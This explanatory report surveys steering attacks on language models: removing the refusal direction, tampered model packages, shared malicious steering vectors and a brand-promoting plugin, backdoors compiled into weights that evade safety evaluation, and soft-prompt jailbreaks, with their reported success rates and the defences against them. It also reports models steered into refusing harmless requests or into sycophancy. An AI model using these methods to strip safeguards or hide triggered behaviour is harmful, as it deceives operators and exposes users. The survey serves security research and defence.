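# Embedding-space steering attacks on language models and how their stealth is measured

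## What does it mean to steer a language model with a vector?

A language model predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. It converts the text into vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers, and computes its prediction from them. Someone with access to these vectors while the model runs can add another vector to them, which changes what the model writes without changing the prompt or the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). Researchers call this steering and developed it to study and adjust the behaviour of models, but an adversary can use it to make a model misbehave. Such an attack is stealthy to the extent that a particular observer, using a particular test, fails to tell the attacked system from a clean one.

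### From a sentence to the next token

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The question "Where is the station?" might become "Where", "is", "the", "station" and "?". Every token in the model's vocabulary has its own row in a large table, and that row is a vector called the token's input embedding. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open chat model from Meta with about eight billion weights, each embedding has 4,096 numbers (Raj, 2026, *How Far Can You Steer?*). At this stage "station" has the same vector whether the sentence is about trains or radio.

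The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in this model. Leaving out some technical detail, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the work of one layer as two additions:

x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ(next layer) = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the vector at the i-th token position. The attention component, Attn, gathers information from that position and earlier ones, and the MLP, a small neural network, transforms the result at that position alone. A position's hidden state is its vector after a given layer. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so the running total is called the "residual stream". Adding a vector from outside is therefore the same kind of operation that the layers perform.

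After some layers, the hidden state at "station" can reflect that somebody is asking where the station is. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The model picks a token, perhaps "The", appends it to the text and repeats the process for the next token.

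### The steering operation

Steering inserts one step into this computation. At a chosen layer, the person steering replaces the hidden state h with

h' = h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α, the steering strength, is an ordinary number that sets how much of v goes in. A negative α pushes the other way. The remaining layers run as usual and process h' as if the earlier layers had produced it.

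The usual recipe for v is a difference of means. One collects N texts that show the wanted attribute and M texts that lack it, records the hidden state for each at the same layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = (1/N) Σ h(text with the attribute) − (1/M) Σ h(text without it)

The subtraction largely cancels what the two collections have in common, leaving their differences. This requires only a way to read hidden states, without any training.

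A toy case shows what α does. Suppose a model whose hidden states have just two numbers. The first tracks the language of the coming reply, negative for English and positive for Spanish. The second tracks how firmly the state holds the subject of the question. (All the numbers in this example are invented, though Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Beyond the Support*, do list answering in another language among the behaviours that a steering direction can adjust.) Over a set of texts with Spanish replies the average hidden state is (2, 2), and over a set with English replies it is (−2, 3). The steering vector is then

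v = (2, 2) − (−2, 3) = (4, −1)

The 4 is the language difference. The −1 is there only because the Spanish texts happened to have slightly vaguer subjects. Suppose "Where is the station?" produces the hidden state (−2, 4). The toy model computes the chance that its first word will be Spanish from the first number alone, using a softmax in which the competing English word always scores zero.

| Steering strength α | Steered hidden state h' | Chance of a Spanish first word | Typical reply |
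|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−2, 4) | 12% | The station is on the left. |
| 0.25 (small) | (−1, 3.75) | 27% | The station is on the left. |
| 1 (moderate) | (2, 3) | 88% | La estación está a la izquierda. |
| 4 (excessive) | (14, 0) | over 99.9% | sí sí sí sí sí sí |

At the small strength, Spanish becomes more likely, but the reply usually stays in English. The moderate strength changes the language to Spanish and leaves the subject nearly intact. At the excessive strength, the reply is certainly in Spanish but is no longer about the station, because the accidental −1, multiplied by four, has erased the subject. The first number is also far outside the range in which the model normally operates.

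Real models follow the same pattern. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, steered three small models towards 150 concepts, on 50 prompts each, and used another model to sort 1.4 million replies into under-steered, successful and over-steered. As α rose, under-steering steadily fell and over-steering steadily rose, so success climbed and then dropped. For example, when the concept was using emojis and the prompt asked what machine learning is, an under-steered model gave a plain definition, a successfully steered one gave the definition with emojis in it, and an over-steered one printed a row of emojis. The useful range of α varied a great deal, and for some concepts a small increase took the model from no effect to nonsense. Across all strengths, only 11 to 23 per cent of replies succeeded, depending on the model and the method. These figures include many strengths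 that were bound to fail, so they are a poor guide to what a well-chosen α can do.

Values of α are also hard to compare across layers and models. Vu and Nguyen (2025) show in *Angular Steering* that hidden states grow longer from layer to layer, so the same addition changes early hidden states more, relative to their length, than later ones. Raj accounts for this by dividing the length of the added vector, αv, by the typical length of a hidden state at that layer. In the toy case, dividing by the length of the one hidden state gives a ratio of about 0.2 at the small strength, 0.9 at the moderate one and 3.7 at the excessive one.

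*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out a second difficulty, which is that a fixed α adds the same push however much of the attribute is already present. If a question already puts the toy model at (2, 3), ready to answer in Spanish, the moderate strength still moves it to (6, 2), although it needed no push.

### Two meanings of "embedding space"

Writers use "embedding space" for both the space of input embeddings and the space of hidden states, which are also called activations. The formula h' = h + αv works in either. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) lists interventions on token embeddings and interventions on activations as separate families of methods. Soft prompting, which trains a few input vectors in place of a written prompt, belongs to the first family, and the paper's own method belongs to the second.

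An input embedding normally corresponds to a token. The embedding table has a fixed number of rows, one for each token, and anything a user types reaches the model as a sequence of those rows. Suppose that each row holds two numbers, with "station" at (1, 3) and "platform" at (2, 2). Adding (0.4, −0.1) to the embedding of "station" gives (1.4, 2.9), which is not in the table. This vector may affect the model much as "station" does, or quite differently, but nobody can type it, and a program that inspects the typed text will not find it. One can look up the nearest token, but it only approximates the vector and may not have the same effect.

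A hidden state has no row in the embedding table, even before steering. The model computes the hidden state at "station" from the whole text up to that point, and many different texts can lead to similar states. After steering, the state h' is usually one that no text in the experiment produced, and perhaps one that no text would produce. A person using an ordinary chat window can't do either kind of steering, because shifting an input embedding requires access to the values passed from the table to the first layer, and shifting a hidden state requires access to the values passed between two layers.

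### Steering as a research tool

Turner and colleagues built each steering vector from a single pair of short prompts. For one vector, they ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted the second set of hidden states from the first, and added the difference to the model's hidden states as it continued the words "I hate you because". The unsteered model continued with an insult, while the steered model wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". In GPT-2-XL, an older model with 1.5 billion weights, adding a wedding vector at the best layer raised the share of continuations containing wedding-related words from about 2 per cent to over 90 per cent. The method appealed to researchers because it needed only two short prompts, with no training and no change to the weights.

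A single pair gives a noisy vector, since "Love" and "Hate" differ in more than sentiment. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) averaged over hundreds of pairs. Both halves of a pair contained the same multiple-choice question, but one ended with the answer letter for the behaviour and the other with the letter for its opposite, so nearly everything else cancelled. The seven behaviours tested included sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and corrigibility (accepting correction by humans). When a user proposed eating only dessert at every meal, Llama 2 7B Chat called it a great idea with the sycophancy vector added and declined to recommend the diet with the vector subtracted.

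Their results are less consistent than that example suggests. On held-out questions about corrigibility, the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with the vector added and 0.45 with it subtracted. For sycophancy, the probabilities were 0.63, 0.60 and 0.56, so adding the vector slightly lowered the probability it was meant to raise. Larger multipliers made the free-form text visibly worse, so the researchers limited the range of multipliers they used.

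Raj used the same method on four models to measure how much a model loses under milder steering. For each behaviour, he chose a strength that kept the loss of accuracy on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning within a limit, then tested the same settings on fresh data. With a limit of one percentage point, 37.5 per cent of the settings still changed the behaviour reliably and stayed within the limit, compared with 72.7 per cent when the limit was three points. Some settings that passed still damaged abilities outside the three tests. So moderate steering often leaves a model working well, but a good score on one benchmark is weak evidence that it has.

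### The refusal direction

Safety training teaches chat models to decline harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues asked whether refusal, too, corresponds to a direction. They studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights. For each model, they took 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded hidden states at the tokens between the user's instruction and the model's reply. At each layer and token position, they subtracted the average harmless state from the average harmful state to get a candidate vector. They kept the candidate that best met three criteria on separate validation data: adding it should induce refusals, removing it should prevent them, and the model should otherwise behave as before.

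Adding the resulting refusal direction made all 13 models decline harmless requests, and removing it made them answer many harmful requests that they had refused before. With the vector added, for example, Google's Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removal differs slightly from the formula above because it subtracts from each hidden state exactly as much of the direction as that state contains, instead of a fixed amount. Steering this way requires white-box access, meaning the ability to read a model's weights and internal vectors, which the publishers of open models give to everybody.

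Arditi and colleagues concede that the refusal direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that steering Llama 3 along either a harmfulness direction, measured at the end of the user's instruction, or a refusal direction could make it refuse harmless instructions. But on a specially constructed task, steering along the two directions had opposite effects. This suggests that a model can represent the harmfulness of a request partly separately from whether it will refuse.

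### One direction or several

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) challenged the claim in the 2024 paper's title that a *single* direction mediates refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, they searched for refusal directions by optimisation rather than by subtracting averages. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. A cone here is the set of all mixtures of a few basic directions with no negative weights. Directions throughout the cone affected refusal, though less reliably as the number of dimensions grew. They also found directions that were independent in a strict sense, meaning that removing one barely changed the presence of the other in the hidden states at any layer. This would be hard to explain if refusal had only one mechanism.

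The study also found that input text can affect such a direction without direct intervention, at least for the one tested. Strings found by an automated search and placed after a harmful request sharply reduced the presence of an independent refusal direction in the hidden states, and the model complied in 36 per cent of cases. However, the search aimed at the same target replies every time, which may have kept it from finding mechanisms that differ more, and it may have missed other regions.

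Later work makes the disagreement look smaller. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed separate directions from 11 sets of prompts, including harmful requests, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. Pairs of these directions typically had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. Yet adding any of them raised refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts, and the balance between the two was almost the same for every direction. The choice of direction mostly affected how the model refused, for instance whether it cited a policy or asked for missing details.

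In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) examine how many directions are needed to steer refusal. For refusals that come from safety training, one direction was enough in both models they tested, and several different directions each worked. For refusals in general, such as those of a model instructed to decline everything, even five directions were not enough. The claims that one direction suffices and that there are several directions are therefore compatible, and both appear to be true for safety refusals.

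Two smaller studies suggest possible reasons for this. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied one model with a billion weights and traced the concentration of refusal in a few directions to training examples whose refusals all begin with similar words. More varied openings could spread refusal across more directions and make it harder to remove. A comparison of four models in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) suggests that larger models use more dimensions for complex behaviours such as refusal. Both samples are too small to settle how the largest current models behave, and Arditi and colleagues warn against assuming that their own result applies to proprietary models.

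### Two measures

Researchers usually measure how often an attack works by its attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a judge counts as answered rather than refused. The judge is generally another model. Arditi and colleagues, for example, used the 159 requests and the classifier from HarmBench, a public collection of tests for this purpose. To save compute, researchers can instead search replies for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and count every reply without one as a success. This method would count a row of emojis from an over-steered model as a success, even though it doesn't answer the request, so rates from different judges are not directly comparable.

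Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(tokenᵢ | the tokens before it) )

If a model gives every token in a text a probability of one in ten, the text's perplexity is 10. Garbled text generally has high perplexity, so "station the ? is Where" scores higher than "Where is the station?" The score depends on the model used to measure it, and steering that model changes the score. When Turner and colleagues added the wedding vector to GPT-2-XL, its perplexity on sentences about weddings fell, while its perplexity on unrelated sentences stayed about the same. Perplexity is also calculated only for text, not for hidden states. Adding a vector to the hidden states doesn't change the typed prompt, so under a separate, unsteered model the prompt's perplexity stays the same and only the reply's can change.

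## Who could add a vector to a model that someone else relies on?

Adding a vector to input embeddings or hidden states requires control of the computer that runs the model, or of something its operator will load onto it. Researchers usually have this control because they run the model themselves. When the model belongs to someone else, how an attacker gains control determines who the victim is and what the victim could have checked beforehand. The user, the operator and the supplier of the model's files may be three different parties, and one of them may know about a change that deceives another.

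### Steering one's own copy

Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open model and remove its refusal direction on their own machine, as Arditi and colleagues did. Stealth doesn't matter here, because the attacker is also the user and knows exactly what changed. Any harm falls on third parties, who have no model to inspect. A high attack success rate on a researcher's own machine is therefore evidence that refusals are easy to remove from an open model, but it doesn't measure whether a victim would notice.

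### A tampered model package

*Embedding Poisoning* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who adds a code file to an open model, leaves the weights unchanged and uploads the package to a sharing site as if it were an ordinary copy. When a prompt matches an entry in a prepared list, the added code changes some of the input embeddings before they reach the first layer. The attacker needs an account on the site and a victim who downloads that copy and lets its code run.

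The victim has the whole package on disk and could read the code or compare the files with the original publisher's. Stealth matters as long as nobody has made that comparison.

The attack makes most sense against an operator who serves other people, such as a company that runs a public chatbot and relies on the model to refuse harmful requests. Because the code acts only on those requests, a lone user who triggers it receives what they asked for and has little reason to object.

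### How people share steering vectors

Steering vectors also circulate separately from models. In llama.cpp, an open-source program for running language models on one's own hardware, they are called control vectors. Debian's manual page for the program lists options to load a control vector from a file, scale it and restrict it to a range of layers. A user can load several at once. The source code includes a tool for making them, *cvector-generator*.

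Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models and datasets, hosts a 2024 collection of ready-made vectors for creative writing, including one that shifts a model's storytelling between an explicit and a descriptive style. *Creative Writing Control Vectors Integration for ExLlamaV2*, a wrapper by another user, loads the same files into a program that has no built-in support for them. In *GLM 4.6 control vectors*, gghfez offers a similar set for a more recent model and tells users to load each vector together with a second, "debias" vector at a fixed strength. People who download these files thus tend to rely on the maker for both the vectors and the settings.

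Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*, found shared vectors for several other model families, including Llama 3 and Mistral Large, and two Python libraries, repeng and steering-vectors, that cover the whole process of making and applying them. They describe this ecosystem as still small compared with model sharing. They created the malicious vectors in their experiments themselves.

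### A malicious vector or dataset

To exploit this sharing, an attacker needs a place to upload the result and white-box access to the model that the victim will steer, which anyone has if the model is open. The victim receives a file of several thousand numbers per layer. Reading the numbers is useless, but the victim can test the vector on ordinary and harmful prompts, or measure how far it points against the refusal direction. If the attacker instead shares the texts used to compute the vector, the victim can read them and compute it themselves. Aidakhmetov and colleagues showed that an attacker can alter these texts so that a victim who computes the vector correctly still gets a harmful one. Stealth matters a great deal in both cases because the victim can examine the vector before choosing whether to load it.

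*Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited eight steering libraries and tools, including llama.cpp, repeng and steering-vectors. None of them checked signatures or hashes or limited the size of the added vector. Four could run code while loading a file. The paper attributes this to pickle, a Python file format that can carry instructions as well as data, although its own table lists the format of one of the four, EasySteer, as GGUF and JSON. All eight let a plugin read and change the hidden states at any layer, which the paper counts as excessive privilege, though changing hidden states is the purpose of a steering library. Seven also allowed access to the user's other files, which is harder to justify.

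As a demonstration, Yan and colleagues built a plugin advertised as making a model refuse more harmful requests. It does so, but it also promotes a brand. On Llama 3.1 8B, the share of replies to neutral shopping questions that mentioned Coca-Cola rose from 26.7 per cent without the plugin to 97.8 per cent with it, while refusals of safety-related questions rose from 84 to 98 per cent. Across five models and six brands, between 62 and 100 per cent of replies mentioned the brand, compared with 4 to 60 per cent without the plugin. A user who tested the advertised function would find that it works well. This attack deceives the person asking the question, who receives an advertisement instead of shopping advice.

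The plugin contains two vectors and a small component that reads the hidden state and picks one of them. When the researchers instead added a refusal vector and a brand vector together, the refusal rate was 56 to 68 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for the full plugin. Switching between vectors requires the victim's machine to run the attacker's code. A llama.cpp control vector holds only numbers, so it could not carry this plugin, though it could still carry a vector that is harmful in itself.

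### A steering effect inside the weights

An attacker who can change a model's weights does not need to add anything while the model runs. In *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors*, a paper from the ACL computational linguistics conference, Yin, Han and colleagues (2026) altered the weights so that the model shifts its own hidden states towards compliance when a piece of text chosen by the attacker, called the trigger, appears. Security researchers call such hidden, conditional behaviour a backdoor.

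The motive for building steering into the weights was a weakness in earlier backdoors, which tied the trigger to an agreeable opening such as "Sure". Models often began that way but still refused, or gave harmless advice on a related subject. Ordinary steering acts on the tendency to refuse rather than on the first word, but it affects every prompt and requires the attacker to control the software that runs the model. Altered weights remove the need for that control because they take effect in whatever software loads them.

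The attacker in this scenario can change the weights before deployment, and might be an outside supplier, an insider or an intermediary. The victim can run any test on the finished model but doesn't know the trigger. Stealth matters more here than in any other case because the attacker wants the model to pass a safety evaluation and stay in use.

Yin and colleagues tested stealth by comparing the altered model with the original when the trigger was absent. They checked whether it refused harmful requests about as often and did about as well on three standard tests, which cover following instructions, school mathematics and avoiding common misconceptions. They took the harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a collection with a scoring guide that marks down vague or useless answers, and had another model apply the guide.

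| Model | Attack success, original model | Altered model, no trigger | Altered model, with trigger | Share of original test scores kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.3% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 97.0% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1.4% | 2.3% | 53.5% | 98.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 4.9% | 6.3% | 45.7% | 97.2% |

On these figures, an evaluator without the trigger would have little reason for suspicion. The match was looser on a second collection of 343 harmful requests, where the altered Llama 3 answered 25.4 per cent without the trigger and the original answered 17.8 per cent. An evaluator might notice that gap, but only if they had the original model for comparison.

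The researchers also had to conceal their change deliberately, by constraining it to stay inactive on ordinary prompts. Without this constraint, Llama 3 answered 63.7 per cent of harmful requests when no trigger was present and kept only 61.2 per cent of its test scores. Even with the constraint, a trigger of one common word left the model answering 61.3 per cent of harmful requests when that word was absent.

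Three existing defences made the attack less successful but did not stop it. Two work on the input, and the third reminds the model to behave safely. On Llama 3, the attack's success rate with the trigger fell from 53.5 per cent to between 10.6 and 14.5 per cent, still well above the original model's 1 per cent. All of these results come from three models with seven or eight billion weights, and Yin and colleagues say that stronger defences, including ones designed for this attack, have yet to be tried.

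### A server in the wrong hands

In the last case, the victim never holds the model's files. Wang and Shu (2023), in *Trojan Activation Attack*, imagine an attacker who has an open model but too little money to retrain it. The attacker adds steering vectors to the model's hidden states and offers the result to the public, for instance through a web service. The attacker leaves users' prompts unchanged, and users see only those prompts and the replies, so stealth depends on whether the replies look normal.

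An intruder or a dishonest employee could also add a vector to a legitimate service's model. They would need control of the software that runs the model, and they would have to deceive the operator as well as the customers. The operator can inspect far more than a customer can, including the running code, the settings and a clean copy's replies to the same prompts. In llama.cpp, for example, a control vector is set in the program's startup options, so the model file doesn't change, but anyone who checks the options can see it. According to a user's complaint reproduced on Good First Issue, changing the vector's strength required restarting the server, and an operator can keep a record of restarts.

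### What file and code checks establish

A hash is a short string computed from the contents of a file. In practice, changing even one weight always changes the hash. If the hash of a download matches the one on the publisher's website, the user has the file the publisher meant to distribute. A digital signature also identifies the publisher, because only the holder of a secret key can produce it. A valid signature shows that the file hasn't changed since it was signed, but not that it is harmless, because the signer may be malicious or may have signed a file that somebody else had already altered.

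Aidakhmetov and colleagues make this point with an even stronger check. In their scenario, the attacker supplies the texts, the vector, a recommended strength and a certificate that lets the user recompute the vector and confirm that it matches. The vector does match, but the harm comes from the texts, which the certificate covers only as the input to that computation.

Code scanners check files for suspicious instructions before anyone runs them, but Yan and colleagues argue that they easily miss code that runs only when a pickle file loads. Yuan and colleagues suggest looking instead for malicious hooks, which are functions attached to a layer to read or change the values passing through it. Legitimate steering uses hooks too, so a person still has to decide whether each one should be there. A simpler defense is to refuse to run any code that arrives with a model or a vector. This would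 stop the tampered package and the brand-promoting plugin, since neither works without its code, but it would not stop a model or vector whose numbers are themselves harmful.

| Where the attacker makes the change | Comparing hashes with a trusted original | Refusing to run bundled code |
|---|---|---|
| Code in a model package | Finds it, if the comparison covers every file and not only the weights | Stops it |
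| Plugin that switches between vectors | Usually no trusted original exists | Stops the switching |
| Plain steering vector, or the texts behind it | Usually no trusted original exists | No effect |
| Weights of a copied model | Finds it | No effect |
| Weights, before the publisher computes the hash | Finds nothing | No effect |
| Settings of a running server | Finds nothing, because the model file is the same | No effect |

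Yin and colleagues call for signed weights and control over who can change them. They also call for build processes that others can repeat, which would help when the attacker is an insider. Where no file check applies, the victim has to test the model's behaviour. Aidakhmetov and colleagues conclude that users should test a shared vector on harmful requests as well as on the harmless ones it was made for. That would expose a vector that weakens refusal in general, but would miss a backdoor unless the tester happened to include the trigger.

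### Closed services

Someone who uses a closed model through a chat window or a programming interface only exchanges text with it, so they can't add a vector to it. They also can't compute its refusal direction, because that requires access to its hidden states. Aidakhmetov and colleagues acknowledge that their attack does not apply to such services. An outsider would first have to break into the provider's systems or get help from an insider.

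A provider could let customers add vectors to its model by selling steering as a feature. Goodfire, for instance, has offered it as a paid service for two open Llama models. The risk depends on which vectors the provider accepts. If customers choose from a menu of attributes within a limited range of strengths, the provider can test every vector in advance. If they can upload their own vectors for an open model, they can compute a refusal direction on their own copy and submit it. For a closed model, they would have to find a useful vector by trial and error, unless the service also returned hidden states. The provider would still see every submitted vector and could reject some, which the publisher of an open model can't do.

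A steering feature would also have to keep one customer's vectors from affecting another's replies. In most of these arrangements, a customer who weakens refusals affects only their own replies, so detecting the change is the provider's concern. The user who complained about restarting llama.cpp wanted to adjust vectors by sending requests to the running server. This is convenient on a private machine, but if the setting applied to everybody on a shared one, one customer could steer another's replies.

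## Why use a vector instead of fixed word substitutions?

An attacker who controls the software that runs a model can usually change its input text as well as the vectors. For example, code in a tampered model package could replace one word with another before the model processes the prompt. Writing such a rule is easier than computing a vector, so the attacker needs a reason to prefer the vector. The arguments for using one are several objections to word substitutions and two claims about vectors, and some are stronger than others.

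### The complaints about substitutions

Suppose a company has trained its cooking assistant to decline questions about wine. An attacker tries to get around this by adding a rule that replaces "wine" with "vino" in every prompt. The rule always inserts the same string, so anyone who notices it can add "vino" to a filter's blocklist. The rule also ignores context. It may work for "Which wine goes with fish?", but it turns "wine vinegar" into "vino vinegar" and spoils a question the assistant would have answered.

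Finding a substitution that works can take a long search. The model may refuse "vino" too, and the attacker may need a string of several tokens to avoid a refusal. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about 2.4 × 10²² strings of five tokens. Someone with white-box access can calculate how a tiny change in an input embedding would affect the model's output. But swapping one token for another is a large change, and the calculation predicts its effect only roughly, so a search program has to try many swaps. Researchers call this a discrete search because it can only pick items from a fixed list. The strings it finds often look like gibberish, and a perplexity filter can flag them.

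In principle, a vector added to the input embeddings avoids these problems. It can move an embedding by any amount in any direction, so the attacker can approach the desired effect in small steps. The typed prompt doesn't change, so a filter has no new string to blocklist or score.

### A point between the words

A toy vocabulary shows what the extra freedom offers. Suppose that the cooking assistant knows four nouns, each with an input embedding of two numbers. The first number sets how strongly the word provokes a refusal, and the model refuses if it is above 2.5. The second sets how clearly the word refers to wine, and if it is below 2.5 the model talks about something else. (All of these numbers are invented.)

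The vector from "wine" to "grape" is

v = (0, 2) − (4, 4) = (−4, −2)

Replacing "wine" with "grape" has the same effect as adding all of v. An attacker who works with vectors can also add half of v.

| Input embedding | Position | Reply to a question about wine |
|---|---|---|
| "wine" | (4, 4) | Refusal |
| "beer" | (4, 1) | Refusal |
| "grape" | (0, 2) | An answer about grapes |
| "water" | (0, 0) | An answer about water |
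| "wine" plus half of v | (2, 3) | An answer about wine |

The vector halfway between "wine" and "grape" gets the attacker an answer about wine, which none of the four words does. Rounding that vector to either word loses the effect.

Yuan and colleagues argue that real vocabularies have such gaps too, because tokens are sparse in the input embedding space. They shifted the input embeddings of ten harmful questions to Llama 2 7B Chat by steadily larger amounts. With small shifts, the model still refused. With large ones, it changed the subject or produced nonsense. In between, it sometimes answered the harmful question and sometimes drifted partly off the subject, so the useful region exists but is less orderly than in the toy case.

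Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Circumventing Safety Alignment in Large Language Models Through Embedding Space Toxicity Attenuation*, give an example of a shift that went too far. They asked a model how to make a bomb and got a recipe for a gin martini. They attribute this to the shifted embedding of "bomb" having come close to "Bombay", which led the model to write about Bombay Sapphire gin.

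### Soft Prompt Threats

Researchers call an attack continuous if its vectors can take any value. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) describes continuous attacks on input embeddings as considerably more powerful than attacks on tokens when the attacker has full access to the model. It also explains that these attacks rely on a model's tendency to continue in the same manner once it has begun an agreeable reply.

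A year later, members of the same group tested this at greater length in *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024). They left the model's weights and the typed request unchanged and placed extra vectors after the request's input embeddings, where the embeddings of further tokens would normally go. They adjusted these vectors until the model was likely to begin its reply by agreeing to the request. This method appends vectors instead of adding them to existing ones, but appended vectors can also lie between token embeddings. The researchers set no limit on how far the vectors could move, because they wanted to find the worst the model would do and were not trying to hide the change.

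The experiments compared this attack with four methods that search for text, using harmful requests from HarmBench and five chat models with seven or eight billion weights each. Two of the models had received circuit breaking, extra training meant to help a model withstand attacks.

| | Attack on input embeddings | Text attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Success on three ordinary models | 100% | 0.5% to 100% |
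| Success on two models with circuit breaking | 100% | 0% to 23.3% |
| Average computing time | 1.1 to 1.4 seconds | 213 to 2,216 seconds |

The attack on input embeddings also reached 100 per cent on Llama 3 70B. Only one text method matched it on the ordinary models, and that method needs a hand-made template for each model. The researchers had no template for the two models with circuit breaking, so they didn't test the method on them.

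The computing times are strong evidence for the complaint about discrete search. A text attack can also be slow because researchers have to check whether each altered text still means the same thing. *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic* (2025) compares changes to tokens with changes to input embeddings on three sets of reasoning questions, and the token changes took longer for this reason.

The results give less support to the complaint about context. Schwinn and colleagues usually fitted new vectors to each request, but they also fitted a single set to half of the requests and tested it on the other half. This fixed set succeeded on 91.6 per cent of the new requests for Llama 2 and on 97.5 and 96.25 per cent for the two models with circuit breaking. A fixed set of vectors can therefore work across many requests. An attacker can also choose new words for each request, so whether a change is fitted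 to its context doesn't depend on whether it uses tokens or vectors.

Giving the attack more freedom did not always help, either. In another experiment, the researchers attacked a version of Llama 2 that its developers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The original model answered 34.5 per cent of 55 questions about the books correctly, and the altered one 3.6 per cent. Adding a single vector, the same for all questions, raised this to 30.9 per cent, but adding 20 vectors raised it only to 25.5 per cent. The researchers think the larger set was fitted too closely to the agreeable opening, which made the rest of the reply worse. They counted a question as answered if any of 20 attempts was correct. Drawing 100 replies from the altered model without any added vectors answered 27.8 per cent of the questions correctly, so repeated attempts may account for much of the gain.

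### What the full answers contained

The 100 per cent success rate in the main experiment depends on a similar count, because Schwinn and colleagues checked the model's reply 20 times while adjusting the vectors and recorded a success if the judge accepted any of those replies. If all 20 replies were harmless and the judge wrongly accepted one harmless reply in 20, independent checks would produce at least one false success for 64 per cent of requests. Checks during a single run are not independent, so the real effect would be smaller, but it would still raise the success rate.

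*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which Schwinn also worked on, examines how often judges make this mistake. It compares four automatic judges, including HarmBench's own classifier, with human labels on 6,642 replies to attacks. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance, and they tended to overstate the attacks' success. This was a hard test, because people labelled only replies that another automatic judge had already marked as harmful. The study also covers only text attacks, so it casts doubt on the 100 per cent figure but does not provide a corrected one.

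Schwinn and colleagues also looked at the quality of the replies. Under attack, all the models wrote text with lower perplexity than usual. Low perplexity can suggest fluent prose, but it can also result from repeating the same few words, because each repetition is easy to predict. The researchers did not check whether the answers were correct, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

*Continuous Embedding Attacks via Clipped Inputs in Jailbreaking Large Language Models* (2024) also reports many unusable replies after similar attacks. It sorts replies into random text, repetition, irrelevant text, refusals that follow an agreeable opening, and real compliance. It counts a reply as a success only if the reply starts as intended, contains no phrase typical of refusals and doesn't consist mostly of repeated tokens. These criteria exclude some of the failures, but irrelevant text could still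 pass.

Zhang and colleagues reran the attack from *Soft Prompt Threats* on five models and had GPT-4o grade the full replies. They counted an attack as successful only if the reply received the top grade of ten, which required a complete answer to the harmful request. The success rate ranged from 41.92 to 89.23 per cent across the models. Some replies collapsed into repetition. In others, the model promised step-by-step instructions, then wrote "Just kidding!" and refused. Others changed the subject, and one request about firearms produced a guide to a video game. The assumption that a model will keep complying once it has started to is therefore only partly right.

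These lower figures come from researchers promoting a rival method, for which they report an average of 88.61 per cent. They used a different set of requests and stopped each run of the older attack early to save time, which may have weakened it. GPT-4o both guided their own method's search and graded the results, which could have favoured their method. In both studies, changing input embeddings often got past a refusal, but the results don't support a success rate close to 100 per cent for useful answers.

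### Words that stand for a vector

Fixed words also cause problems as backdoor triggers. *EmbedX* (Yan, Li and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) gives the example of the trigger "truck". American users might type the word by chance and set off the backdoor, but British users who say "lorry" would never do so. To make "lorry" work as well, the attacker has to prepare new training examples and retrain the model, which may then partly forget the first trigger.

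EmbedX uses a vector as the trigger instead of a fixed word. The attacker, who supplies the model and controls its training, inserts the vector among the input embeddings and trains the model to respond with a chosen output. The attacker then alters the input embeddings of several ordinary words so that each is close enough to the vector to have the same effect. A user still has to type one of these words to activate the backdoor, so the text still contains a trigger.

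EmbedX, the vector attack, succeeded almost every time on four models with seven to nine billion weights. In the same comparison, the success rate of an older method with fixed trigger words never fell below 95 per cent. The vector's advantage was speed, since adding another trigger word took less than a second with EmbedX and between two and a half and ten minutes with the older method.

Whether the vector reduced accidental activation depended on the method it was compared with. When the triggers were common words such as "report" and "balance", one earlier method produced the attacker's output on 18 to 86 per cent of prompts without the trigger, compared with 1 per cent for EmbedX. Another text-based method, which requires two triggers in different places, stayed at 2 per cent or less for nine of the ten words tested. That method took several minutes of extra training per word, so the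 vector again mainly saved time.

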